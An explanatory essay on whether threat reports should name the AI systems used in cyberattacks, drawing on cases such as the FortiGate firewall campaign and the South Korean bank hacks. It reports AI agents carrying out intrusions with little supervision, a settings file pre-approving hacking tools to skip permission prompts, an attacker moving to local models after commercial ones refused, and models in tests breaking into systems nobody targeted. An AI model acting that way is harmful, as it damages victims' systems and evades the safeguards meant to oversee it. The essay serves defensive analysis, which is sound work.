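# Should incident reports name the AI systems used to carry out an attack?

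## What it means to name an AI system in an attack report

A threat report is a published account of malicious activity, usually covering how attackers got into computer networks, what they did there and what other defenders should check. Attackers now use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants) to write code, plan break-ins and run hacking tools, so report writers must also decide whether to name the AI system. Some name the model and its maker, while others write only that the attacker used commercial AI services. A campaign against corporate firewalls in January and February 2026 was reported both ways within two days.

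Between 11 January and 18 February, a Russian-speaking attacker, or perhaps a small group, broke into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls, made by Fortinet, in over 55 countries. The main account is *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale*, which Amazon's threat intelligence team published on the Amazon Web Services (AWS) blog on 20 February, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The attacker scanned the internet for firewalls with open management pages and tried commonly reused passwords, which worked where the owner required only a password and didn't depend on any new flaw in the product. They then took each firewall's configuration file, which contained more passwords and the layout of the network behind it. The attacker used AI services to write much of the code and to produce step-by-step attack plans with time estimates and expected success rates. Once, they gave an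 AI service the whole internal layout of a victim's network, including working passwords, and asked how to get into the machines they could not yet access.

Amazon named FortiGate, Veeam Backup & Replication, which is backup software that the attacker targeted once inside, and open-source tools such as gogo, Nuclei, Meterpreter and Impacket. It also listed two internet addresses that the attacker had used and reported that "AWS infrastructure was not observed to be involved". It wrote that the attacker used "at least two distinct commercial LLM providers", one mainly for development and planning and another for extra help inside a particular network. Amazon, which has a financial stake in the AI company Anthropic, did not name the providers and gave no reason.

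The names came out a day later, on 21 February, when the blog Cyber and Ramen published *LLMs in the Kill Chain*. The cloud security company Aviatrix lists it alongside Amazon's post among its sources on the campaign. According to CyberInsider, the blog analysed an exposed server that held more than 1,400 of the attacker's files. One was a custom program called ARXON, which sent data about victims' networks to DeepSeek, from the Chinese company of the same name, and to Anthropic's Claude, and got attack plans back. Folders labelled "claude" and "claude-0" held task outputs and saved prompts. A Claude settings file pre-approved a list of hacking tools so that the software could run them without asking for permission. Another research group, Ctrl-Alt-Int3l, also traced the AI tools to Claude and DeepSeek, according to Risky Bulletin's *AI-driven hacking campaign breaches 600+ Fortinet devices*.

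This supplies the details Amazon left out fairly well, though not completely. CyberInsider hedged, writing of "what appears to be the same" campaign. Logs on the server covered 2,516 targets in 106 countries, but these were targets the attacker's software worked through, not necessarily firewalls it got past, so there is no real conflict with Amazon's figure of 600. The reports differ on what DeepSeek did. In Cyber Security News' *Hackers Leverage DeepSeek and Claude to Attack FortiGate Devices Worldwide*, DeepSeek wrote the attack plans while Claude produced vulnerability assessments and ran hacking tools. Risky Bulletin agrees about Claude but has DeepSeek writing scripts for reconnaissance and for extracting configurations. Neither version clearly matches Amazon's description of a main planner and a supplementary planner, so readers still can't say with confidence which of Amazon's two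 unnamed services was Claude.

### Levels of naming

Amazon differs from Cyber and Ramen in how specifically it names the AI system. Five levels of naming are worth distinguishing, and the same attack can be described at each.

| Level of naming | The FortiGate campaign in one sentence |
|---|---|
| Category only | The attacker used at least two commercial AI services. |
| Provider | The attacker used AI services from Anthropic and DeepSeek. |
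| Product or model family | The attacker used Claude and DeepSeek models. |
| Exact version | The attacker used version X of Claude and version Y of DeepSeek. |
| Route of access | The attacker reached Claude through service P and DeepSeek through service Q. |

The letters stand for details that neither Amazon nor the press accounts of the Cyber and Ramen post give. Amazon described the tools only by category, and so did much of the early coverage. Bloomberg's *Hackers Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in Weeks, Amazon Says* (2026) refers to "widely available artificial intelligence tools", and the entry in a public database of AI incidents, OECD's *AI-Driven Cyberattacks Breach 600+ Firewalls Globally in Five Weeks* (2026), refers to "commercially available AI tools".

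A provider is the company that makes an AI model or offers access to it. For Claude, naming the model family as well as the provider adds little, since most people who know one name know the other. Naming the exact version adds more, because a company can change a model's behaviour and safeguards between releases, so a finding about an old version may not hold for the current one.

An author can know how an attacker got access to a model without knowing which version the attacker used. Some attackers open an account with the model's maker. Others go through a reseller, which sells or relays access to another company's model, with or without permission. The trade is large. *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that the security firm Team Cymru found more than 10,000 relay servers masking malicious AI use from China. Companies also run relays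 of this kind for legitimate reasons, to store repeated queries and cut their bills. The route of access matters for naming because the model's maker may see only the reseller's account and not the person behind it.

Investigators can sometimes fill in every row of the table. In the autumn of 2026, an attacker stole customer data from several South Korean banks, and the security firm CrowdStrike found the attacker's files. Bot Mutiny's *Hacker Used ARTEX AI and Claude Agents to Target South Korean Banks* (2026) relays the details. The attacker ran ARTEX, a Chinese-made suite for penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weak points, normally with the owner's consent). Its main model was DeepSeek v4.1-flash, which the attacker "likely" reached through a reseller that CrowdStrike identified by its domain. The attacker also used the models GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code sessions.

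Claude Code is a harness, meaning software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic makes it, and it normally runs Claude models, but a user can connect it to another company's model. Naming Claude Code is therefore not the same as naming a Claude model. News coverage soon blurred this distinction. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reported that the suspect used ARTEX and "Anthropic's Claude Code", which is accurate but incomplete. *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (Coker, 2026) shortened this to ARTEX "and Claude". Most readers would take that to mean that a Claude model helped steal the banks' data, yet none of the three models CrowdStrike listed is a Claude model. One may still have taken part, since CrowdStrike's quoted words don't specify which model ran the attacker's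 other Claude sessions, as Bot Mutiny points out.

Coverage of the FortiGate attack also became less accurate over time. The Hacker News first reported, correctly, that Amazon had not named the AI tools. In March, The Hacker News (2026) wrote that Amazon had detected an attacker using "services like Anthropic Claude and DeepSeek". The names were circulating by then, and the outlet attributed them to Amazon even though Amazon had left them out.

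### Who writes and who appears

Threat reports fall into two groups according to what the author can see. In an own-system report, a provider describes misuse of its own models. The provider works from telemetry (its records of accounts, prompts and outputs) and can hardly avoid naming itself. In an outside report, the author describes misuse of someone else's model. Amazon's post is an outside report, as are those from CrowdStrike and Cyber and Ramen. Outside authors mostly see what the attacker left behind, such as scripts, settings and folder names.

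Investigators and AI providers can combine the evidence each holds. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking attacker who had tried to exploit more than 460 targets. Files on the attacker's own server contained signs that the attacker had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, but no chat logs. According to Unit 42, OpenAI confirmed that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules, and that it had disabled an account it believes belonged to the campaign before Unit 42 contacted it.

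Security firms and cloud companies write most of the outside reports discussed so far, but victims and governments write them too, and they tend to know different things. After the Korean attacks, the banks reported how many customers were affected, with about 25,000 at Shinhan Bank, 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank, according to *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026). *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reported on 6 October that officials had told the public they believed the attacker had used ARTEX. Journalists mostly pass on what others have found, and as the Claude examples show, a name can become less specific or be attributed to a different source when they do.

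An attack report might name the maker of the model, the maker of the harness, the reseller, or the cloud host whose machines the attacker rented. These can be four separate businesses, and an author may have good evidence about one and none about the others. In the FortiGate case, Team Cymru looked up one of the two IP addresses that Amazon had published and found a service there labelled CyberStrikeAI, the name of an open-source harness. It also saw traffic from that address to FortiGate devices. Team Cymru's *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage* names the harness and its developer, who goes by Ed1s0nZ, and gives the hosting company for each of 21 addresses running the software, including Tencent, Alibaba and DigitalOcean. It doesn't name a model used in the attack. The Hacker News then reported that the attacker had used CyberStrikeAI "to execute the attacks", a stronger claim than a label on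 a server can support by itself.

Harness makers can be individuals working under an alias, and they react to publicity. *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Autumn-27, the developer of ARTEX, stopped releasing the tool publicly after cybersecurity firms linked it to the bank attacks. Autumn-27 maintained that the tool was for security testing.

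Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without its maker seeing how they use it. The "provider" of such a model may therefore be its maker or someone else who hosts it. DeepSeek has released models this way and also sells access to models on its own servers. If a threat report says only "DeepSeek", it could mean that the company processed the attacker's requests and has records of them, or that the attacker ran a copy on rented hardware and the company has no record of the requests. Unit 42 avoided this ambiguity in its case by reporting that the attacker had connected directly to DeepSeek's own service. Amazon's phrase "commercial LLM providers" suggests that the attacker in the FortiGate case also used hosted services, but it doesn't identify who hosted them.

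### Attacker, victim, product and AI system

Arguments about naming often confuse the attacker, the victim, the vulnerable product and the AI system. Amazon made a separate choice about each. It described the attacker as Russian-speaking, probably after money and of low to medium skill, but did not identify anyone. It named no victims and listed only their regions. It named the vulnerable product in its headline, even though the weakness was in how owners had configured their firewalls.

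Naming an attacker is an accusation, and it may fall on the wrong person or country. Naming a victim can hurt people who have already been harmed. Naming a product helps its owners protect themselves. FortiGate owners, for example, learned from Amazon's post which settings to check and which passwords to change. The name of the AI system would have given them almost nothing more to do. This is probably the best argument for leaving that name out, and it is a decent one for a report that Amazon addressed to defenders.

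But Amazon did not follow that rule consistently. It named Nuclei, gogo and Impacket while warning that security professionals use these tools all the time and that finding them on a network proves little. It was therefore willing to name legitimate software that criminals had misused, even when the name was of limited help in detecting an attack. A general reluctance to name tools does not explain why the post left out the AI providers' names. Amazon also probably knew who at least one of the providers was, because its analysts had worked from files on the attacker's publicly accessible server, counted two distinct providers and described the role of each.

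An attack that a person orders is different from one that a model starts on its own. In all the cases above, a person set out to break into other people's systems and used AI to do it. This is deliberate misuse even when the software carries out most of the steps. Unit 42's attacker gave an opening instruction over the messaging app Telegram. DeepSeek, running in a harness called Hermes Agent, then searched for vulnerable systems, gave up on one product as a poor target, researched others and launched attempts against a new one, with no further human instructions in the recovered session. The agent chose many of the steps, but a human had ordered the attack. During tests, models have also broken into systems that nobody told them to attack. In those cases the "attacker" may be the company testing its own product, and there may be no criminal to describe. Public language easily blurs this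 distinction. Smalley's article reports that South Korean authorities believed AI agents likely "caused" the bank hacks, while CrowdStrike was pointing to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province.

### The question in full

Deciding whether reports should name the AI system means deciding who should name what, to whom, when, and on what evidence.

Who does the naming matters because a provider with telemetry and a blogger with a folder listing know different things. What they name involves both the level of naming and which company in the chain the name belongs to. The audience matters too, because a name left out of a public post can still be shared with people who could act on it. Amazon wrote that it had shared intelligence with "relevant partners", but did not disclose whether Anthropic or DeepSeek were among them. If they were, both could have looked for the accounts involved without any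 public naming, so Amazon's silence looks much worse if they were not.

Amazon published two days after the last activity it had observed. One day later, someone else published what Amazon had left out. An author who withholds a name cannot control how long it stays unpublished, at least when the attacker has left the evidence on an open server.

Unit 42's report is most useful in its treatment of evidence, because it grades its claims. Unit 42 named DeepSeek as the attacker's main AI tool based on session logs. It named Codex but wrote that it could not verify its use. It named Claude Code but played down its role, because the tool's history held ten entries in three sessions, consisting of model checks, connection tests and one request to install software. This is close to an exclusion statement, a statement that a particular AI system was not used. Unit 42 also separated what the AI had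 attempted from what the attacker achieved by hand. The confirmed thefts of data, from three organisations, came from the manual work, and the recovered DeepSeek session ended without a successful break-in. A news item that the hacker "used DeepSeek, Codex and Claude" would have been defensible, but would have left out nearly all of these distinctions.

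## How investigators find out which AI system was used

A report that names an AI system may cover up to four questions: whether the attacker used AI at all, which model, which version, and how much of the work the model did. Investigators often have good evidence on one of these and almost none on the others. The table ranks the main kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest.

| Evidence | Did the attacker use AI? | Which model? | Which version? | How much did it contribute? |
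|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider telemetry | Yes | Yes | Yes | Often, for work done through the provider's service |
| Prompt logs and settings files from the attacker's machine | Yes, if there are logs | The one the attacker asked for | Often | Logs can show it, settings cannot |
| Malware that calls a model | The attacker built it to | Usually | Often | Only what the design allows |
| Style of the code | Often | Rarely | No | Hints at most |
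| The attacker's own claim | Perhaps | Unreliable | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Speed | Perhaps | No | No | No |

The order is rough. For instance, investigators can learn more from a full set of session logs than from a provider's sparse record of a reseller's account.

### Provider records

The provider's telemetry is the strongest evidence because the provider runs the model and doesn't have to infer which one was used. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of its own models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It states that the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic presumably knows the exact versions, but its summary gives only the families.

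Telemetry is also the best evidence of how much an AI system contributed to an attack, which an outside investigator could hardly quantify. Anthropic could distinguish between attackers who asked Claude for help writing malware, attackers who had it run commands on victims' networks, and operations in which agents worked for hours or days with little supervision. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* used the volume and tempo of requests to estimate that AI had done about 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic also gives accounts involved in misuse a risk score from 0 to 100, based partly on how much the model contributed to the harm the user asked for.

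Figures for the share of tactical work done by AI need careful reading because they depend on what counts as work. Choosing a victim may take a person one minute and matter more than a thousand automated scans. Anthropic found that in the cases in its September report, humans still chose the targets and reviewed the results, and several of the most serious break-ins came from operations where a human directed every step.

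A provider also sees only what passes through its own service. Anthropic can see someone use Claude to prepare a propaganda campaign, but has to rely on public reporting and data from other platforms to follow the campaign once the material is published. Outsiders normally can't inspect a provider's records, so they have to trust the provider's account of them.

### Files from the attacker's machine

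Investigators can learn almost as much from complete prompt logs as from a provider's telemetry. The research group OALABS recovered enough of one attacker's work to describe the prompts as vague and low-skill, and to report that Claude researched exposed services, wrote exploit code and harvested data. Lawfare, which quotes OALABS, names the models as Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. With these details, investigators can answer all four questions without help from a provider.

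Settings files and folder names are weaker evidence. The FortiGate attacker's open server held both, and they showed which AI tools the attacker had set up. But a settings file can be left over from an experiment, and it doesn't record what the model did.

Investigators may also know more than they publish. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* describes an investigation by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, into an attacker who built an attack framework from "an AI coding chatbot", a prompt and a set of agent instructions. Investigators who could identify these components may well have known which chatbot the attacker used.

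### Malware that calls a model

Some malware contacts an AI model while running, and its code usually contains the model's name. One example is PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program that the security firm ESET discovered. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), it has a module called "GeminiAutomationAgent" that converts what is on the phone's screen into structured text and sends it to Google's model gemini-2.5-flash-lite. The model replies with an action and screen coordinates, and the malware carries out the tap or swipe.

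The malware's code identifies the exact version of Gemini and the route of access, because the malware contacts Google's own web address for Gemini. The code shows less about what Gemini contributed to the attack. Early public reports described the malware as using Gemini to keep itself pinned in the phone's list of recent apps. Google found that the model's goal came from a separate routine rather than the main prompt, and concluded that the developers probably meant the malware for several kinds of task. The code therefore shows what Gemini could have done on an infected phone, but investigators would need records of the requests to establish what it did. The attackers could also change the Gemini access keys remotely, so a key found in one copy of the malware may not lead to all the accounts involved.

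None of this shows who or what wrote PROMPTSPY. An attacker can hand-write a program that calls Gemini, or have another company's model write it.

### The May 2026 zero-day

Google's report, published on 11 May 2026, also describes a case in which the evidence was mostly how a script looked. Google had found well-known criminal hackers planning a mass attack together. Their tools included an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The exploit was a Python script that bypassed two-factor authentication (the second step of a login) on a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computer systems. To use it, an attacker first needed a valid username and password.

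O'Brien's *‘It’s here’: Google issues dire warning after catching hackers using AI* (2026) reports that Google told the tool's maker about the flaw and notified law enforcement. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that a patch followed, and that the criminals' errors in implementing the exploit had probably interfered with its use anyway. Google said only that its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use.

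Google Threat Intelligence Group had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and turn it into a working exploit. It pointed to the script's many explanatory notes, written as if for a student, and to its textbook formatting, detailed help menus and neat code for coloured text. The script also contained a made-up CVSS score, the standard rating for how severe a flaw is. This is probably the most telling detail, because an unreported flaw would have no published rating and a criminal has little reason to invent one.

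These features are good evidence that a language model wrote the script, or at least tidied it up. They are much weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit. Google relied on the type of flaw to argue that a model had found it. The developer had written an exception into the login rules that contradicted their purpose. Google argued that conventional scanning tools, which look for crashes and unsafe handling of data, tend to miss such errors, while the best language models are good at spotting them. That is plausible, but human reviewers find logic errors too. Google offered the script's features as examples, so it may have had other evidence that it didn't publish.

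Google didn't identify the model, the criminals or the vulnerable tool. About the model, it wrote only that "we do not believe Gemini was used". The other obvious candidate was Claude Mythos, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier as exceptionally good at hacking. Google later told Bloomberg that it did not believe either Mythos or Gemini had created the exploit (Curry, 2026, *Google Reports First AI-Built Zero-Day Exploit as Cyber Model Fears Grow*). O'Brien worded it as "most likely not" either model.

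### How far code style can go

The style of code can occasionally reveal what an attacker asked a model for. Google Threat Intelligence Group found comments in CANFAIL, malware used against Ukrainian organisations, that pointed out which blocks of code did nothing. It concluded that the attacker had probably asked a model for filler to hide the malicious parts. Investigators can't use style to identify code that a model wrote and a person then cleaned up. This may be one reason why Google suspects there are many more AI-made zero-days than it can trace, a suspicion reported in Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026).

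Researchers seem more optimistic than Google about telling models apart. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) released a classifier that attributes C programs to particular models. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) argues that each model leaves its own structural fingerprint, and cites earlier work in which a classifier exceeded 95% accuracy across five models.

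The classifier in that test chose among five known models, but an attacker may have used a sixth. *AICD Bench* (2026) calls attribution to individual models "increasingly impractical" as the number of models grows, and proposes attributing code to model families instead. The method in *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) separated models such as DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma well, but it needed about 2,000 samples, and an investigator may have only one script. It also needed the probabilities that the suspect model assigns to pieces of code.

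Investigators who guess the model from a script's style can easily be wrong. Suppose that three models account for 50%, 30% and 20% of AI use among attackers, and that the style of one script fits all three equally well. The style then doesn't change those odds, so reports that name the most likely model will be wrong half the time.

Now suppose the second model is three times as likely as either of the others to write in the script's style. Bayes' rule multiplies each model's share by its relative likelihood of producing that style, which gives weights of 50, 90 and 20. The second model's chance is 90 out of 160, or about 56%, so naming it would still be wrong 44% of the time. To be 95% sure, an investigator would need a style that the second model is about 44 times as likely to produce as either of the others.

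A classifier that was 95% accurate across five models, with its errors spread evenly, would meet that threshold with a ratio of 76 to 1. Laboratory accuracy would therefore be good enough if it carried over to real attack scripts. It may not, because attackers edit code, mix in other people's code and switch to models the classifier wasn't trained on. There are also no reliable figures for which models attackers use. Market share among ordinary customers is a poor substitute, since attackers may well prefer different models.

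### The attacker's claim and the attacker's speed

Attackers and the people who sell tools to them sometimes name the AI, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate. ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks* gives the example of Xantharox, a toolkit advertised on the dark web as a custom AI for hacking, which ran on open-source tools and public models, including Gemini. Such claims are worth following up, but a report that relies on a seller's claim alone is repeating an advertisement.

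Speed is even weaker evidence. The German web hosting company Mittwald disclosed in November 2026 that an attacker had compromised 56 customer projects. The attacker got in through a flaw in its MCP server, which let customers connect AI assistants to their hosting accounts. According to the company's timeline (Cornelißen, 2026, in *Mittwald*), the attacker first tested the flaw on 21 October, exploited it on 27 October within minutes of registering a new account, and stayed until Mittwald noticed on 4 November.

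Mittwald's managing director, Robert Meyer, said the attacker appeared to have used AI tools, because at times "only seconds passed" between steps that would take a human much longer. The company gave no other evidence, according to *Alleged AI-aided cyberattack exploits assistant interface to breach German web host* (Martin, 2026). It did not immediately respond when asked how it had distinguished AI tools from conventional scripts. The distinction matters because attackers have long written scripts that run one step after another in seconds.

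The attacker came in through a connection that Mittwald provides for AI assistants, but this also doesn't show what tools the attacker used. Mittwald had promised a detailed report, which Cornelißen was still waiting for on 13 November, and better evidence may yet appear. Logs showing the attacker adapting to each unexpected error within seconds would be more persuasive than speed, although a well-written script can handle some errors too.

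Anthropic also relied on tempo in its November 2025 estimate, but with better reason than Mittwald, which used tempo to establish that any AI was involved at all. Anthropic already knew from its own records that the attacker was using Claude, so it only needed tempo to help estimate how much of the work Claude was doing.

### Resellers, stolen accounts, mixed models and local models

Even a good log can name the wrong model, because the log on an attacker's machine records the model the attacker requested, and a reseller may supply a different one without saying so. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) audited 17 unofficial resellers and found undisclosed substitution of models. Its tests compared the resellers' answers with those of the genuine models, but according to the paper, passing these tests does not prove that a service supplies the genuine model. Anthropic describes a criminal group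 that sold cheap access to Claude while sending customers' requests to another company's model. An attacker who bought that service could sincerely believe they had used Claude, and their logs would also show Claude.

Software names can be similarly misleading. Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that one Chinese group ran a program called Claude-Relay-Service to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts. An investigator who found only that name on a server might reasonably identify Claude as the system used and be wrong about most of the traffic.

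When an attacker uses a stolen account, the provider's records still identify the model correctly, but they name the account's owner instead of the attacker. Anthropic describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a model on a customer's account. A report that says such an attack "came from" a named company's AI account could wrongly blame the company whose keys were stolen.

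Attackers also combine models. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, reconstructs an operation in which one person in Taiwan ran 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to take part in the attacks. The operator turned to modified models running on local hardware, which were less effective and made more mistakes. A list of every model used in the operation would be accurate, but it would not distinguish the models that refused to attack from the ones that carried out the attacks.

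The local models in that case left no telemetry with any provider. Acronis could describe them only because the operator's whole system was open to inspection. If the operator had kept it hidden, every AI company could have searched its records honestly and found no sign of the model that carried out the attacks.

### What an exclusion statement proves

Google's sentence about Gemini is an exclusion statement, and it is hard to assess because Google didn't say what it was based on. The company may have searched its telemetry for the exploit and found nothing. Or it may have judged from the code, since the same sentence cites "the structure and content of these exploits" as grounds for Google's confidence that the criminals used AI. A search of records could be strong evidence, but a judgement from style would have all the weaknesses described above.

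Mythos belongs to Anthropic, so Google could not have searched its own records for it. Google could have had two other reasons for its comment, though the press accounts mention neither. About 40 organisations had access to Mythos at the time, according to Curry, so an ordinary criminal was unlikely to have it. Google was also part of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using Mythos defensively, and could have asked Anthropic to check.

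The statement also rules out only Mythos and Gemini. It does not rule out other models from the same companies, such as Claude Opus and Google's open-weight Gemma family.

A search that finds nothing is stronger evidence against a model's use if it was likely to detect that use. Suppose the provider of the model with a 50% share in the earlier example searches its records and finds nothing. If the search would catch 95% of real uses, the chance that the attacker used this model falls from 50% to about 5%. If it would catch only 60%, the chance falls to about 29%, which is too high to rule the model out. The other models also become more likely. After a perfect search, the second and third models rise from 30% and 20% to 60% and 40%, even though there is no new evidence about either of them.

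To check an exclusion statement, a reader needs to know what the provider searched for, such as the exploit's text, the target's name or the attacker's internet addresses. The reader also needs to know which dates, products and account types the search covered, and whether it included traffic from resellers and cloud platforms. Ideally, someone outside the company should have seen the results. Providers can give most of this information in two or three sentences without exposing customers or detection methods.

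Anthropic's September report does somewhat better by stating that none of the misuse cases it describes involved its Fable or Mythos models, except one case of illicit distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers. Disclosing the exception makes the rest of the statement more believable. But Anthropic chose these cases as its most notable and novel, so Fable or Mythos may have been misused in cases it left out. Anthropic also sells Fable, so it has a commercial interest in making this statement.

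Exclusion statements are still worth publishing, because wrong names spread. OECD's *Google Blocks AI-Driven Cyberattack Exploiting Zero-Day Vulnerability* (2026), an entry in its database of AI incidents, appears to describe the May zero-day and reports that the criminals used Mythos. The entry's summary is labelled as AI-generated. A second entry, OECD's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit in Major Cyberattack Attempt* (2026), refers only to generative AI. Readers of the first entry can correct the error only because Google made a statement about Mythos.

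### Wording that matches the evidence

Analysts who attribute attacks to groups already express uncertainty by calling links "suspected" and rating their confidence as low, moderate or high. When Google can't yet tie a cluster of activity to a known group, it gives the cluster a label beginning with UNC, for "uncategorised", so that it can discuss the activity without guessing. Incident reports could handle uncertainty about which AI system was used in much the same way.

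| Suggested wording | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The attacker used model X (confirmed) | The provider's records match the attack |
| High confidence in model X | Session logs, or malware that contacts the maker's own service |
| Moderate confidence in model X | Settings files, or logs of requests sent through a reseller |
| Low confidence in model X | The attacker's claim, or a style match to one model family |
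| AI use likely, model unidentified | Strong signs of AI in the code, with nothing that separates the models |
| Automation observed, AI use possible | Speed alone |

Investigators should grade their confidence in the model's version and its contribution to the attack separately from their confidence in which model was used. They might have high confidence in the model, low confidence in the version and no idea how much the model contributed. Unit 42 came close to this when it graded its claims about DeepSeek, Codex and Claude Code separately.

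Investigators also need to distinguish likelihood, which describes the event, from confidence, which describes the quality of the evidence. SecurityWeek's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit* quotes Google as having high confidence that the criminals "likely leveraged" an AI model, which means Google has good evidence that AI use was probable. The same sentence on Google's own page omits "likely", which brings it close to a claim that AI use happened.

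On this scale, Google's finding would be "AI use likely, with high confidence; model unidentified; Gemini believed not to have been used, basis not stated." Mittwald's would be "Automation observed, AI use possible."

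## What current threat reports name and leave out

Most published reports of AI-assisted attacks do not name the model. Daniel Miessler, who writes a security newsletter, tracks these attacks on the website *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026). As of 17 November 2026, it listed 289 attacks since January 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that the attacker used AI. The site names the model in 119 of them (41%).

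Miessler grades the evidence for each entry. He counts 146 attacks as "confirmed", meaning the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator has said that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as telemetry, recovered prompts or malware that calls a model. Another 110 are "strong", meaning a credible security firm or agency inferred the use of AI from what the attacker left behind, such as code comments that look machine-written. The remaining 33 are "suspected", because the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim.

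The grades cover whether the attacker used AI, not which model. AI use is confirmed in 146 attacks, but only 119 entries name a model, so at least 27 confirmed attacks have no named model. The true number is probably higher, because some of the named models likely belong to entries with weaker grades.

Whoever writes an incident report sometimes could hardly have known which AI system was used. The site has 32 entries for 2023 and 2024, and the labels of 15 describe cloned voices, swapped faces or other deepfakes, including the fake video call that fooled an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong. The target of a scam like this sees the video but not the software that made it, so the 170 entries without a name include some where nobody withheld it.

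Eight of the 32 labels mention ChatGPT. All eight come from OpenAI's own disclosures, and Miessler grades them as confirmed. OpenAI exposed five state-backed groups in February 2024, together with Microsoft, and three more that October. Two other labels mention Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models from several companies, so readers can tell how the attackers accessed a model but not which one. In entries from January 2025, the label for APT42, an Iranian group, mentions Gemini, while the label for APT43, a North Korean group, mentions only "public AI tools".

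Miessler's headline figures do not break down the naming rate by type of publisher. The early labels suggest a wide gap, with providers naming their own products and accounts of deepfake scams rarely naming any. But 32 labels are a small sample, and a label can leave out a name that the full entry contains.

Only 57 of the 289 attacks have reports from two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have reports from only one, and the last 31 appear only in an incident database. Readers therefore have at most one independent account of about four in five attacks, and if its author doesn't name the model, nobody else is likely to. The FortiGate campaign was unusual because a second author published the names within a day.

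The site counts published reports, as Miessler warns on its front page, so it misses attacks that nobody wrote up. Its entries rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Attacks may have increased that much, or more people may have been looking for AI in them. One publication can also change the totals a lot. The five groups that OpenAI and Microsoft jointly exposed make up almost a fifth of the 2024 entries.

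Much of the misuse in a provider's own records never becomes an entry. In a separate study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covered only accounts with enough detail to classify the attackers' techniques. The number of attacks may differ, since one attacker may use several accounts and some accounts may never have reached a victim. Still, this partial count from one company for one year is almost three times as large as Miessler's total for nearly four years and all publishers.

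The totals also change from day to day. In *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, Miessler (2026) reported 286 incidents on 18 November, three fewer than the site had shown for the day before, presumably because he had written the newsletter earlier. He also said he had "definitely missed some and gotten some wrong".

The share of reported attacks in which AI did the attack work itself has risen from none of 27 in 2024 to 13 of 80 in 2025 and 79 of 177 so far in 2026. If a criminal uses a chatbot to correct the grammar of a scam email, the chatbot's name hardly matters, because any of them would do. But readers have more reason to ask which model was used, and why its safeguards didn't stop it, when it runs commands on a victim's network. So the share of reports in which a missing name leaves a real gap is probably growing.

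### Anthropic on Claude

Anthropic's report of September 2026 covers seven kinds of misuse, from cyberattacks to weapons development. It names Haiku, Sonnet and Opus for the cyber cases as a whole, so a reader can't tell which of the three a given attacker used. Haiku is the smallest and cheapest, and Opus is the most capable. Closing accounts would do less to prevent an attack that needed only Haiku, because many other companies offer a model of that strength.

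The first two cyber cases, one about spies and one about criminals, also contain no version numbers. Outsiders have sometimes identified the Claude model more precisely than Anthropic has. For example, Lawfare's account of the OALABS investigation names Opus 4.5, although the investigators had only the attacker's files.

Anthropic calls the spies GTG-20006. Its attribution matches public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run Wi-Fi for hotels and changed their DNS records, which devices use to find services on the internet. Guests' devices then contacted the group's servers, which offered them malware for Windows, Android or iPhones. The group was particularly interested in people connected with Ukraine, including officials and drone makers. Microsoft had already described the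 method in July, under the name CaptiveCrunch.

At almost every stage of the operation, Anthropic writes that the group used "AI". It names Claude only twice in the case study, when it says that the group's human members mostly stepped in to adjust Claude Code skills (saved instructions for the coding tool) and that the group used Claude to alter malware that security products had detected. Claude probably did most of the other AI work too, since the report is about misuse of Claude. But attackers often combine models, so the group could have used another company's model at some stages. Anthropic could have removed the doubt by writing "Claude" wherever its telemetry showed that the group used Claude.

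Anthropic was much more specific about the criminals, whom it suspects of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it. It gave three aliases for one French-speaking operator and the web address of the operator's shop for stolen payment cards. It also reported that the operator used ten computers rented through Amazon's AWS EC2 service to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code.

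Anthropic named Amazon's cloud as a service that a criminal had misused, but Amazon did not name Claude in its FortiGate post. Both services were ordinary commercial products that an attacker had used for crime. Amazon's omission did not reflect an industry norm that Anthropic also followed.

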